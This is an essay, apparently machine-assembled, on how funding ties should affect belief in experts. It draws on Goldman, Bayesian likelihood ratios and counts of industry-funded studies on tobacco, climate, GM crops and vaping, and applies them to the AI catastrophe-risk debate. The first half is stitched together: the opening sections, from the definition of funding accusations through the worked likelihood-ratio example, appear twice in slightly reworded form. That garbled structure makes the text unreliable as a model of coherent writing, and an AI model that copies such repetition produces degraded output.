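# When a Funding Accusation Counts as Evidence: Tests from Tobacco, Climate, GM Crops and Vaping, Applied to the AI Risk Debate

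## What a funding accusation claims and how it bears on belief

A funding accusation is the claim that someone holds or voices a view because of who pays them or what they own. Critics made it against the scientists who defended cigarettes, and both sides have often made it in the disputes over climate change, genetically modified (GM) crops and vaping. It is now common in the debate over whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Some of these accusations are correct. But even when one is right about the money, a listener may still have little idea what to believe, because people on a payroll often tell the truth, and mistakes are also common among people with no funder.

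The AI risk debate has two broad camps. *Risk advocates* are people and organizations who argue that advanced AI could cause catastrophe and call for limits on it. *Risk skeptics* argue that such a catastrophe is unlikely, that advocates exaggerate the risk, or that the risk doesn't justify the limits. AI companies employ people in both camps, so neither is simply "the industry".

Each camp has a standing charge against the other. The *capture charge* is that advocates exaggerate the danger to win favorable regulation, money or attention for themselves or their funders. The name comes from "regulatory capture", in which a firm bends its regulators to its own ends. David Sacks made this charge against the AI company Anthropic in October 2025, when he was the White House's AI adviser. The *doubt-merchant charge* is that skeptics manufacture doubt about a real danger to protect an industry,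 as tobacco firms did. Critics make this charge when they compare AI firms to cigarette makers.

Both charges start from a *tie*: a salary, a grant, shares, a consultancy or a donation. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, a philosophy paper on how laypeople can choose between rival authorities, remarks that an expert's interests are among the easier things for a novice to find out. But the accusation is really about what effect the tie had on the speaker, which is much harder to find out.

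### Lying, bias and selection

Money can act on public debate in at least three ways, and accusers seldom specify which one they mean.

*Lying* means conveying something the speaker disbelieves, even if every sentence is true. In *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, Fang, Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an investigator with pharmaceutical funding who truthfully reports that some patients improved but leaves out that most did not. It seems fair to count this as lying, because the investigator knows the report gives a false impression.

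*Bias* is when a speaker comes to believe what it is profitable to believe. Goldman's example is an expert witness whom defense lawyers regularly hire for one kind of civil suit. Her future work depends on how strongly she testifies for them today, so she has an economic reason to see the evidence the defense's way. Even if she is sincere, her opinions will be less accurate than they would be without the fees.

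*Selection* is when a funder gives money, staff or a platform to people who already hold the view it favors, without changing anyone's mind. If ten specialists in a hundred doubt some danger and a trade association pays for those ten to publish and tour, the public hears a lot of doubt from ten people who sincerely hold it.

A statistical link between funding and conclusions doesn't show what caused it. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. He reasonably treats this as a test of how experts perform under a conflict of interest. But companies might have pressured authors, authors might have grown fond of the drugs, or companies might have paid mostly for studies of drugs they already expected to do well. A reader should trust a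 favorable company report less in all three cases, though the authors deserve blame in only some of them.

The distinction also determines what counts as a defense. If an AI researcher can show that she was writing about catastrophe ten years before her first grant, she has a good answer to the charge that she made up the worry for the money or that the money gave it to her, but not to the charge that funders chose her because she was already worried.

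### Paid testimony and paid argument

Boswell, in *The Life of Samuel Johnson, LL.D*, records a conversation of May 1784 in which Sir James Johnston said he ignored the lawyers who argued before the House of Commons because they were paid to speak. Johnson replied, "Nay, Sir, argument is argument," and said that one could not help attending to the arguments if they were good. But a listener might disregard testimony if he knew that someone had bought it. Johnson used an image from Bacon to explain the difference. Testimony is like an arrow from a longbow, whose force depends on the archer's strength, while argument is like an arrow from a crossbow, which has the same force even when a child shoots it.

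A speaker's motives are part of the evidence when a listener accepts a claim on the speaker's word, but they stop mattering when the speaker lays out steps the listener can check. A motive doesn't refute the claim in either case. Whether an AI system could escape human control, for example, doesn't depend on anybody's salary. To conclude that a claim is false because the speaker is paid to make it, an accuser needs a further premise, that people paid this way are wrong about such questions more often than they are right, and accusers rarely supply it.

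Johnson's line between argument and testimony is hard to apply to a technical dispute, because most of the arguments there depend on testimony. Goldman distinguishes *exoteric* statements, whose truth a novice can check, from *esoteric* ones, which only specialists can check, and he presumes that esoteric statements make up a large part of any expert's premises. A novice who follows an argument about how AI systems behave in training may find every step valid and still be taking the experimental results on trust. Goldman allows that a novice can get some sign of who knows more by watching a debate and noticing that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves objections standing. He warns that polish and quickness can give the same impression. Skilled debaters have both, and a funder can pay for coaching.

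Logic textbooks have mostly been harsher on funding accusations than Johnson was, classing them as *ad hominem*, or attacks on the person, which they treat as a fallacy. Hitchcock's *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* describes the textbooks' "circumstantial" variety as alleging that a self-interested motive or a dogmatic bias is the source of the opponent's position, which is almost exactly what a funding accusation does. Pragma-dialectics, a school of argumentation theory, turns the textbook view into a rule of discussion that forbids personal attacks. If a speaker breaks the rule, the attack should not change anyone's belief in the conclusion.

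On the Bayesian account, by contrast, a belief is a probability, an argument is evidence that should raise or lower it, and information about the speaker is relevant whenever it affects how much weight the speaker's word deserves. *Bayesian Informal Logic and Fallacy* analyses a range of traditional fallacies this way and finds more merit in them than logicians generally admit. In *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*, Bhatai and Oaksford (2015) measured how much personal attacks on a speaker changed people's degree of belief. They report that people are extremely sensitive to whether the attack is relevant to the truth of the matter, which a flat rule against personal attacks can't explain. They also doubt that jurors can suppress this sensitivity when a judge tells them to ignore a witness's bad character.

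That people respond to ad hominem arguments doesn't show that they ought to, of course. The case for "ought" comes from the probability theory.

### The likelihood ratio

Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, set out the calculation. The measure they use is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false:

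P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

Multiplying the listener's prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio above 1 raises belief, and a ratio below 1 lowers it. A ratio of exactly 1 means the evidence was equally likely either way, so belief should not change.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance (odds of 1 to 1) that a certain AI system can evade its operators' controls. A researcher then says that it can. She would say this 90% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, since she is sometimes mistaken. Her statement is therefore 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The listener's odds rise to 4.5 to 1, which is a probability of 4.5/5.5, or 82%.

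If a hired speaker replaces her and makes the assertion 90% of the time whether or not it is true, his ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1, and the listener stays at 50%. I suspect listeners most often overreact by letting their belief fall below 50%. Discovering that a speaker is a mouthpiece should return listeners to what they believed before he spoke, but it gives them no reason to believe the opposite.

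## What a funding accusation claims and how it bears on belief

A funding accusation is the claim that someone holds or voices a view because of who pays them or what they own. Critics made it against the scientists who defended cigarettes, and both sides have often made it in the disputes over climate change, genetically modified (GM) crops and vaping. It is now common in the debate over whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Some of these accusations are correct about the money, but a listener can still learn little from them about what to believe, because people often tell the truth when they are paid and are often wrong when they are not.

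The AI risk debate has two broad camps. *Risk advocates* are people and organizations that argue advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and call for limits on it. *Risk skeptics* argue that such a catastrophe is unlikely, that advocates exaggerate the risk, or that the risk doesn't justify the limits. AI companies employ people in both camps, so neither is the same as "the industry".

Each camp in the AI risk debate has a standing charge against the other. The *capture charge* is that advocates exaggerate the danger so that regulation, money or attention will favor them or their funders. It is named after regulatory capture, in which a firm gets its regulators to serve its interests. David Sacks, as the White House's AI adviser, made this charge against the AI company Anthropic in October 2025. The *doubt-merchant charge* is that skeptics manufacture doubt about a real danger to protect an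 industry, as tobacco firms did. Critics make it when they liken AI firms to cigarette makers.

Both charges start from a *tie*: a salary, a grant, shares, a consultancy or a donation. The tie is often easy to find. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, a philosophy paper on how laypeople can choose between rival authorities, remarks that an expert's interests are among the easier things for a novice to find out. But the accusation is about how the tie affected the speaker, which is much harder to find out.

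### Lying, bias and selection

Money can act on a public debate in at least three ways, and accusers seldom specify which one they mean.

*Lying* means saying something the speaker believes is false. It seems fair to include cases in which every sentence is true but the speaker knows that the impression they give is false. *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, by Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, gives the example of an investigator with pharmaceutical funding who truthfully reports that some patients improved but leaves out that most did not.

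*Bias* is when the speaker comes to believe what is in their financial interest. Goldman's example is an expert witness whom defense lawyers regularly hire for a certain kind of civil suit. Her future work depends on how strongly she testifies, so she has a financial reason to see the evidence the defense's way. Even if she is entirely sincere, her opinions are likely to be less accurate than they would have been without the fees.

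*Selection* is when a funder gives money, staff or a platform to people who already hold the view it favors, without changing their minds. If ten specialists in a hundred doubt some danger and a trade association pays for those ten to publish and tour, the public hears a lot of doubt from ten people who sincerely hold it.

A statistical link between funding and conclusions doesn't show what caused it. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. He reasonably takes this as a test of how experts perform under a conflict of interest. But companies might have pressured authors, authors might have grown fond of the drugs, or companies might have paid mostly for studies of drugs they already expected to do well. A reader should give a favorable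 company report less weight in all three cases, though the authors deserve blame in only some of them.

What counts as a defense also depends on this distinction. Suppose an AI researcher can show that she was writing about catastrophe ten years before her first grant. That is a good answer to the charge that she made up the worry for the money, or that she came to believe it because of the money, but it doesn't answer the charge that funders chose her because she was worried.

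### Paid testimony and paid argument

Boswell's *The Life of Samuel Johnson, LL.D* records a conversation of May 1784 in which Sir James Johnston said he ignored the lawyers who argued before the House of Commons because they were paid to speak. Johnson replied, "Nay, Sir, argument is argument." He said a listener could not help attending to good arguments, but might disregard testimony he knew had been bought. Borrowing an image from Bacon, he compared testimony to an arrow from a longbow, whose force depends on the archer's arm, and argument to an arrow from a crossbow, which has the same force even when a child shoots it.

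A speaker's motives are part of the evidence when a listener accepts a claim on the speaker's word, but not when the speaker lays out steps that the listener can check. Motives don't refute the claim in either case, because whether an AI system could escape human control doesn't depend on anybody's salary. To conclude that a claim is false because someone is paid to make it, an accuser needs the further premise that people with such pay are wrong about such questions more often than right, and accusers rarely supply it.

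Johnson's line is of limited help in a technical dispute, because most of the arguments fall on the testimony side. Goldman distinguishes *exoteric* statements, whose truth a novice can check, from *esoteric* ones, which only specialists can check, and he presumes that esoteric statements make up a large part of any expert's premises. A novice who follows an argument about how AI systems behave in training may find every step valid and still be taking the experimental results on trust. Goldman allows that a novice can get some evidence of who knows more by watching a debate and noticing that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves objections standing. He warns that polish and quickness can give the same impression, and money can buy coaching in both.

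Logic textbooks have mostly been harsher on funding accusations than Johnson was. They class them as *ad hominem* attacks, or attacks on the person, which they treat as fallacies. Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, describes the textbooks' "circumstantial" variety as alleging that the opponent's position comes from a self-interested motive or a dogmatic bias. That is nearly the definition of a funding accusation. Pragma-dialectics, a school of argumentation theory, turns the textbook verdict into a rule of discussion against attacking the person, and holds that an attack that breaks the rule should not change anyone's belief in the conclusion.

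On the Bayesian account, by contrast, a belief is a probability, an argument is evidence that should raise or lower it, and information about the speaker is relevant whenever it affects how reliable the speaker's word is. *Bayesian Informal Logic and Fallacy* examined a range of traditional fallacies this way and found more merit in them than logicians generally admit. Bhatai and Oaksford (2015), in *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*, measured how much personal attacks shift belief. They report that people are extremely sensitive to whether the attack bears on the truth of the matter, which a flat rule against personal attacks can't explain. They also doubt that jurors can suppress this sensitivity when a judge tells them to ignore a witness's bad character.

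That people respond to ad hominem arguments doesn't show that they ought to, of course. The case for "ought" comes from probability theory.

### The likelihood ratio

Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, set out the calculation. Their measure is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false:

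P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

Multiplying the listener's prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio above 1 raises belief and one below 1 lowers it. A ratio of exactly 1 means the evidence was equally likely either way, so belief should not change.

Suppose a researcher says that an AI system can evade its operators' controls, and a listener initially gives this claim a 50% probability, or odds of 1 to 1. She would say this 90% of the time if it were true and, because she sometimes makes mistakes, 20% of the time if it were false. Her statement is therefore 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The listener's odds become 4.5 to 1, which is a probability of 4.5/5.5, or about 82%.

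A hired speaker, by contrast, might make the assertion 90% of the time whether or not it is true. His ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1, so the listener stays at 50%. Listeners probably overreact most often by dropping below 50%. Discovering that a speaker is a mouthpiece should return them to what they believed before he spoke, but it gives them no reason to believe the opposite.

Usually the listener doesn't know which kind of speaker they have. Hahn and colleagues handle this by averaging over the possibilities, weighting each by its probability. With a 50% chance that the speaker is the hired kind:

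- if the claim is true, the chance of hearing it is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.90
- if the claim is false, the chance of hearing it is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55

If an accusation raises the chance of a hired speaker from zero to one half, the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.64 and belief in the claim falls 20 points, to 62%.

Suppose the listener tests the speaker, and the result cuts the chance that he is hired from 50% to 20%. The chance of hearing the claim if it is false drops to 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.34, the ratio rises to about 2.65, and belief rises to 73%. If the result instead raised the chance that he is hired to 80%, belief would fall to 54%. Either shift takes fairly strong evidence. To move from 50% to 20%, the result must be four times as likely from an honest speaker as from a hired one, and an impression that he is sincere is much weaker evidence than that.

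Suspicion also limits how far a speaker can raise a listener's belief, an effect Hahn and colleagues describe as a levelling out. Suppose the honest researcher never asserts the claim when it is false. If there is an even chance that the listener is hearing the hired speaker instead, the ratio is 0.90/0.45 = 2 and belief stops at 67%. Better credentials can't raise it further. That takes evidence about the speaker's motives or evidence from someone else.

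Selection can produce the same result even when everyone is honest. Imagine a hundred researchers who judge independently and are all as reliable as the honest one above. About ninety will assert the claim if it is true, and about twenty will if it is false. A funder who wants the claim aired can find a spokesperson in either case. A listener who hears only from that spokesperson will hear the claim whether or not it is true, so the ratio is practically 1. If the listener had picked the same researcher at random from the hundred, her assertion would have carried the full ratio of 4.5.

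The rule that a hired speaker leaves belief where it was has two exceptions. The first is the dependable liar, who is more likely to assert something when it is false. Hahn and colleagues note that a listener should move away from what such a person says, though such liars are probably rare, since a speaker motivated by money will usually say the profitable thing whether or not it is true. The second is a motivated speaker with a weak case. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) models a listener who suspects the speaker of steering toward a conclusion. Such a speaker would pick his strongest evidence, so if that evidence is weak, the listener can infer that he probably had nothing better, and belief can fall below its starting point. A well-funded group that makes a poor argument may therefore hurt its own side more than if it had said nothing.

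A study by Hahn and colleagues suggests that people reason in roughly this way. It asked 97 sixth-form students in South Wales to rate how convinced a listener should be by short dialogues, including one about the safety of a new drug and one about a new GM crop. In the drug dialogue, the evidence was either one experiment or fifty, and the speaker had read about it either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email. Stronger evidence and better sources both raised the ratings, and a good source raised them more when the evidence was strong, as the multiplication in the formula implies. However, the dialogues were about unreliable sources such as a circular email, which differs from an expert paid by an interested party.

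### Whose payoff

Research on paid advice fills part of that gap. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, built a model of a listener who knows that the adviser may want something. It has three ingredients: the reward the speaker gets if the listener follows the advice (R_S), the reward the listener gets (R_L), and the speaker's benevolence, a number λ between 0 and 1. The speaker cares about a blend of the two rewards:

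R_joint = λ × R_L + (1 − λ) × R_S

At λ = 1 the speaker cares only about the listener's good, and at λ = 0 only about their own. Speakers tend to say whatever will get the listener to act in the way that best serves this mix of interests. The listener then considers how likely this speaker would have been to give the same advice if it were bad. A large commission "explains away" the recommendation, because the commission would have been enough to produce it, but this effect is weaker when the speaker is more benevolent.

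In their simulations, advice from a purely selfish speaker leaves the listener's belief unchanged, as with the hired speaker above. But when the researchers asked 77 people to rate a credit card that someone had recommended for a referral bonus, their ratings fell below neutral if the recommender was a stranger. The researchers think participants allowed for the possibility that the card was bad for them, which the simulations left out.

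*Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* tested the model on a larger scale in two experiments with American participants. The first (N = 626) used scenarios about advice on a credit card, a house and a prescription. In the credit card scenario, the adviser was a stranger, a neighbor, a close friend or a romantic partner, with a bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. Larger incentives lowered trust, but less so when the adviser cared about the participant. The model's average predictions correlated with average ratings at .94 or above in all three scenarios. These correlations are less impressive than they look, because a crude rule of thumb (benevolence minus incentive) explained the same share of the variance, about 32%, and did slightly better on a standard measure of fit.

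The second experiment (N = 555) tested the model against the rule of thumb in cases where adviser and recipient gained together. They split the card bonus equally, the houses with high commissions also sold at steep discounts, and drug companies paid doctors according to their past success in treating patients. Here larger incentives raised trust. The model again matched the average ratings (.96 in each scenario), while the rule of thumb predicted the wrong direction, most clearly for the credit card. However, the experimenters explained beforehand that the rewards went together and excluded 83 people who didn't understand this.

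*Under the Influence* (2026), a paper on how well AI language models weigh motivated advice, describes a Bayesian model of this sort as the best account of how people weigh it. That is a little generous given the first experiment. The paper also reports that listeners fail to allow for speakers who anticipate how they will be interpreted and exploit it.

For the AI dispute, the shared-payoff result matters more than the quality of the fit, because it means the size of a financial tie is not enough to judge by. An AI executive who calls for regulation might profit from rules that burden smaller rivals and do the public no good, or might profit only if the technology turns out safe for everyone. The executive could own the same shares in either case. An accuser who wants the tie to count against the executive has to argue that the first case is the real one, and the public, unlike the participants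 in the experiment, gets no explanation of the payoffs beforehand.

The paper also suggests how this kind of reasoning could feed polarization. Suppose an advocate asserts a danger and a skeptic denies it, each with the accuracy of the honest researcher in the worked example. A listener who trusts both, or who thinks both are mouthpieces, ends up back at a 50% probability that the danger is real. After hearing the same two people, a listener who trusts only the advocate ends at 82%, and one who trusts only the skeptic ends at 18%. Funding accusations change the balance only when listeners believe them more about one side than the other, which is a good reason to apply the same tests to both.

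### What else a novice can go on

Interests are only one of the five sources of evidence that Goldman lists for choosing between experts who disagree:

- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against their rivals'
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals of the experts by people qualified to judge them, including formal credentials
- evidence of the experts' interests and biases
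- the experts' track records

He holds that if a novice has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no such evidence about the other, and nothing else to go on, the novice is justified in trusting the second more. The last condition rarely holds in a dispute as public as the one over AI.

Goldman shows that the number of experts who agree on a claim can be worthless as evidence for it. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, a hundred of them are no better evidence than one. A second expert's agreement counts only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false. Experts who run separate experiments meet this condition, and so does someone who checks a colleague's reasoning for errors. Goldman also worries about bias that affects a whole field. A research community might habitually overstate the strength of its evidence to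 outsiders to improve its funding prospects, and then agreement within the field would prove little. This is close to the capture charge, though he had no particular field in mind.

He thinks track records may be the novice's best source of evidence. Only specialists can assess some predictions today, such as the date of a distant eclipse, but anyone can check them once the day arrives. This works poorly for predictions of AI catastrophe, because by the time anyone can check them, it is too late for the result to be useful. Novices can still check the smaller claims that both camps make along the way.

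### Five tests

Goldman's list and the arguments of accusers and defenders in the older disputes suggest five tests that someone without technical training can apply to a funding accusation. Two come directly from Goldman: whether independent experts agree, meaning qualified people whose income and standing don't depend on either side's funders, and whether the speaker's factual claims have later proved false. The other three concern the funding tie itself: internal documents, which show what speakers and funders wrote when they didn't expect the public to read it; prior positions, which are views the speaker is on record as holding before the tie existed; and statements against interest, which harm the speaker's finances, standing or legal safety.

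None of the five tests catches every problem. Private letters are strong evidence of lying but nearly useless for detecting bias, because people who have convinced themselves of the profitable view will write the same thing to their colleagues as to the newspapers. Selection is the hardest to detect by examining individuals, because the individuals are neither lying nor biased.

| Test | Lying | Bias | Selection |
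|---|---|---|---|
| Internal documents | Yes, if private and public statements conflict | Rarely, since a biased speaker is sincere in private too | Only if the funder's files record whom it sought out and why |
| Prior position | Partly: a switch after the money arrives is suspicious, but may be bias or an honest change of mind | Partly, for the same reason | Partly: an unchanged view fits selection but doesn't prove it |
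| Statement against interest | Yes: a costly statement counts against lying for pay | Yes, though less strongly | No: a funder can pick people who are sincere and brave |
| Refuted claims | Only if the speaker repeats a claim after learning that it is false | Yes, if the errors keep favoring the funder | Weakly: a funder's picks can share the same errors |
| Agreement of independent experts | Indirectly: it can expose a false claim, but not the speaker's state of mind | Yes, if funded experts lean away from unfunded ones | Yes: it shows how common the view is among people the funder didn't choose |

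## How strongly funding predicted conclusions in tobacco, climate, GM crops and vaping

If a hired speaker would make a claim whether or not it was true, hearing the claim gives a listener no evidence for it. To see how closely funded experts fit this description, researchers sort the papers on a disputed question by funder and compare their conclusions. They have done this for tobacco, vaping and GM crops, and less directly for climate change. The differences range from so large that the funder's name nearly predicts the conclusion to so small that a reader could easily miss them.

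### The four disputes

**Tobacco.** By 1950 medical journals had published strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer. In 1954 the heads of the largest US cigarette companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* (Braun, Klingelhöfer and colleagues, 2024), the public relations executive John W. Hill had convinced them that funding science would serve them better than avoiding it. Their money gave more prominence to scientists who doubted the link, and in 1999 the companies still maintained that nobody had proved the harm. In the 1980s much of the argument moved to passive smoking, where the industry again paid for studies and consultants. Both questions are now settled against the companies. *The Health Effects of Passive Smoking* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2015), an overview of 16 meta-analyses,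 found that the odds of lung cancer were about 27% higher among people who breathe other people's smoke.

**Climate.** Climate scientists hold that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels is warming the planet. Skeptics answered that the warming was natural, small or harmless. ExxonMobil and foundations of the Koch family, whose fortune comes partly from oil refining, funded think tanks that published the skeptics' work, and some energy companies funded individual researchers. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses the research, called human influence on the warming unequivocal. Researchers still disagree about how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide causes and what the warming will cost.

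**GM crops.** Farmers first planted GM crops commercially in 1994. Opponents claimed that eating them could damage health, and the companies that sold them, Monsanto above all, employed many of the scientists who reported that they were safe. Opponents had funders too. *Characterization of scientific studies usually cited as evidence of adverse effects* traces three of those studies to the group of the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini. They were funded through a committee backed by a foundation that has publicly supported campaigns against GM crops. In *Conflicts of interests, confidentiality and censorship in health risk assessment*, Séralini's group accuses many of its critics of hiding links with biotechnology firms. The US National Academies of Sciences found no substantiated evidence in 2016 that GM foods were less safe than conventional ones. How long insect-resistant varieties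 keep working before the insects adapt is less settled.

**Vaping.** Of the four disputes, the one over e-cigarettes is the least settled. Supporters say e-cigarettes are a much safer substitute that helps smokers quit, and opponents say they addict young people who would never have smoked. Tobacco companies sell e-cigarettes, and drug companies, which sell rival quitting aids, also fund researchers in the field. *A thematic analysis of tobacco industry responses to the Scottish Government's consultation* lists evidence for both sides. Public Health England found in 2015 that e-cigarettes are around 95% less harmful than cigarettes, and a 2022 Cochrane systematic review found high-certainty evidence that they help people quit. In another review, young nonsmokers who vaped were about three times as likely to take up smoking as those who did not, but one analysis could not establish whether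 vaping was the cause.

### What the counts found

The best-known count, *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998), covered 106 reviews. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. Barnes and Bero also checked whether the reviews' quality, peer-review status, topic or year of publication could explain the difference, but only an author's tie to the industry predicted the conclusion.

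Because passive smoking is now known to be harmful, these figures give the denominator of a likelihood ratio, which is how often each group concluded "not harmful" when that was false. Reviewers with tobacco ties did so 94% of the time. Even if they would always have reached that conclusion had it been true, the ratio could be at most 1/0.94, or about 1.07. A reader who thought "not harmful" was 50% likely should therefore have moved to 52% at most. The same conclusion from a reviewer without ties could have had a ratio as high as 1/0.13, or about 7.5, and moved that reader to 88%.

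The gap looks even larger for vaping. In *A conflict of interest is strongly associated with tobacco industry-favourable results*, Pisinger and colleagues (2019) had two assessors judge the blinded abstracts of 94 studies of what e-cigarette fluid and vapor contain or do to cells. Of the papers without a financial tie, 95.1% found potential harm, compared with 39.4% of those with one and 7.7% of those with a tie to the tobacco industry. The first two percentages work out to 58 of 61 papers and 13 of 33. Only three papers without a tie found no harm, which helps explain why the estimated odds ratio of 67 has a confidence interval of 8 to 553.

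Two other analyses of vaping research found weaker links overall. In *The fallacy of science is science*, the odds of a favorable result were 4.7 times as high for papers with any declared tie, about 30 times as high for those with a tobacco tie, and 2.9 times as high for those with a drug-company tie. *Conflicts of interest in research on electronic cigarettes* analyzed 404 publications and found that those with a tie were 2.23 times as likely to favor e-cigarettes. Most of the ties in that analysis were to drug companies.

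In *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Stance on Tobacco Harm Reduction*, Hendlin, Vora and colleagues coded 826 articles, including letters and editorials, for whether they supported replacing cigarettes with supposedly safer products. They found support in 95% of the articles with e-cigarette industry money, 88% of those with tobacco money, 72% of those with drug-company money and 41% of those with no industry money.

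For GM crops the gap is much smaller. Diels, Cunha and colleagues, in *Association of financial or professional conflict of interest to research outcomes*, classified 94 articles on the health risks or nutritional value of GM products. In 41 of them, at least one author worked for a company with a commercial interest in the product. All 41 were favorable, but so were 39 of the other 53. Company funding did not predict favorable conclusions: five of the six company-funded papers were favorable, against 29 of the 37 papers without company funding that reached a clear verdict. This is weak evidence that funding had no effect, because only six papers had company funding and about half the articles declared no funding.

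The larger follow-up, *Conflicts of Interest in GM Bt Crop Efficacy and Durability Studies* (Guillemaud, Lombaert and Bourguet, 2016), covered 672 articles on how well Bt crops control pests and for how long. Bt crops produce a bacterial toxin that kills insects. The researchers could determine ties for 579 of the articles, and 40% of those had a conflict of interest. Outcomes were favorable in 54% of the articles with a conflict and 36% of those without.

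Medicine provides a baseline for these four fields. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) pooled studies that compared company-sponsored research on drugs and medical devices with research that had other sponsors. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favorable efficacy results and 1.34 times as likely to reach favorable overall conclusions.

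Climate research has no equally direct count of papers by funding source and conclusion. The closest evidence is Farrell (2016), *Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change*, a computer analysis of about 40,000 texts by 164 organizations skeptical of climate change. Groups with corporate funding wrote more of the polarizing material, and their themes differed from those of other groups. The study covers campaigning, so it doesn't show how a company grant affects a climate scientist's findings.

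Several of these studies report odds ratios, which people often misread as ratios of probabilities. The French National Committee Against Smoking, in *Tobacco and vaping industry skews studies to favor its commercial interests* (2024), describes vaping studies with a conflict of interest as 91.5 times more likely to report less harm. But 91.5 is Pisinger and colleagues' odds ratio for strong or moderate ties. About 5% of the untied papers found no harm, so even if every tied paper had found no harm, the ratio of probabilities would be only about 20. In Diels and colleagues' data, all 41 papers with a company employee were favorable, which makes the odds ratio infinite, but those papers were only 1.4 times as likely as the others to be favorable.

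The table gives the counts as percentages so they can be compared. Each ratio is the first percentage divided by the second, except the one for drugs and devices.

| Papers counted | Conclusion that suits the industry | With a tie | Without | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews of passive smoking (Barnes and Bero) | Not harmful | 94% | 13% | 7 |
| Laboratory studies of e-cigarettes, tobacco ties only (Pisinger and colleagues) | No potential harm found | 92% | 5% | 19 |
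| The same studies, any industry tie | No potential harm found | 61% | 5% | 12 |
| Articles on replacing cigarettes, any industry tie (Hendlin and colleagues) | In favor | 81% | 41% | 2.0 |
| Bt crop studies (Guillemaud and colleagues) | Crop works, or keeps working | 54% | 36% | 1.5 |
| GM food and feed studies, company employee as author (Diels and colleagues) | Safe or nutritious | 100% | 74% | 1.4 |
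| Drug and device studies (Lundh and colleagues) | Favors the sponsor's product | | | 1.3 |

### Why the gap differs between fields

Much of the variation comes from what researchers without industry ties conclude. On GM food, three-quarters of them already reach the verdict companies want, so the companies' own scientists can't be much more favorable. Only 13% of reviewers without industry ties concluded that passive smoking was harmless, so the tobacco industry had to find or create nearly all of its support. A small ratio therefore doesn't show that a field's researchers resist money better, because the evidence may have suited the funder anyway.

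The size of the gap also depends on what the assessors counted. Pisinger and colleagues asked whether a paper found potentially harmful effects or substances. A laboratory study of an inhaled aerosol can easily meet that test, and a chemist who finds a toxic compound in the vapor could still think that smokers should switch. Hendlin and colleagues asked about switching, and the articles without industry money divided almost evenly, with 41% in favor and 49% against. Their sample also shows a gap of similar size between countries, with support for switching in 65% of articles with a British first author and 35% of those with an American first author. National differences in public health opinion could explain much of that gap, though funding may explain some of it, since the study doesn't report how industry money was divided between the two countries.

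The kind of tie matters too. In the GM food studies, industry employment was associated with favorable papers, while grants were not, though the evidence on grants comes from only six papers. In vaping research, drug-company money has a much weaker link to the conclusion than tobacco money does. Hendlin and colleagues found that funding was linked to conclusions almost as strongly in empirical papers, where data might be expected to limit bias, as in other papers. E-cigarette money raised the odds of a favorable stance about 16-fold in empirical papers and 20-fold in the rest, and drug-company money raised them 2.1-fold and 2.4-fold.

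Companies can also get favorable papers by choosing the question. Guillemaud and colleagues found that 61% of studies of whether Bt crops control pests favor the company, compared with 30% of studies of whether the control lasts. The first topic made up 51% of papers by researchers with company ties and 30% of papers by other researchers. The paper's counts imply that if the untied researchers had divided their work between the topics as the tied ones did, their share of favorable papers would have risen from 36% to about 41.5%. So roughly 5.5 points of the 18-point gap come from the choice of topic, even if no one shaded a result. The other 12 points remain when the topic is the same, and they could come from bias, the selection of researchers or the framing of findings. The paper also raises the possibility that authorship or funding statements changed after the results were in, in which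 case the conclusion would have led to the company tie.

Lundh and colleagues found that the usual checks on a trial's methods, such as whether patients were properly randomized, did not explain why company-sponsored studies had more favorable results. A company can run a sound trial against a weak competitor, or test the competitor at a dose that makes it look bad. So a reader who finds no flaw in a sponsored trial still has some reason to wonder about the trials the company decided not to run.

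### From a pattern to a single study

An association between funding and conclusions across a hundred papers changes how much weight to give the next paper, but it can't show which papers are wrong. Two of the 31 tobacco-affiliated reviews concluded that passive smoking was harmful, and 10 of the 75 reviews without tobacco ties wrongly concluded that it was not.

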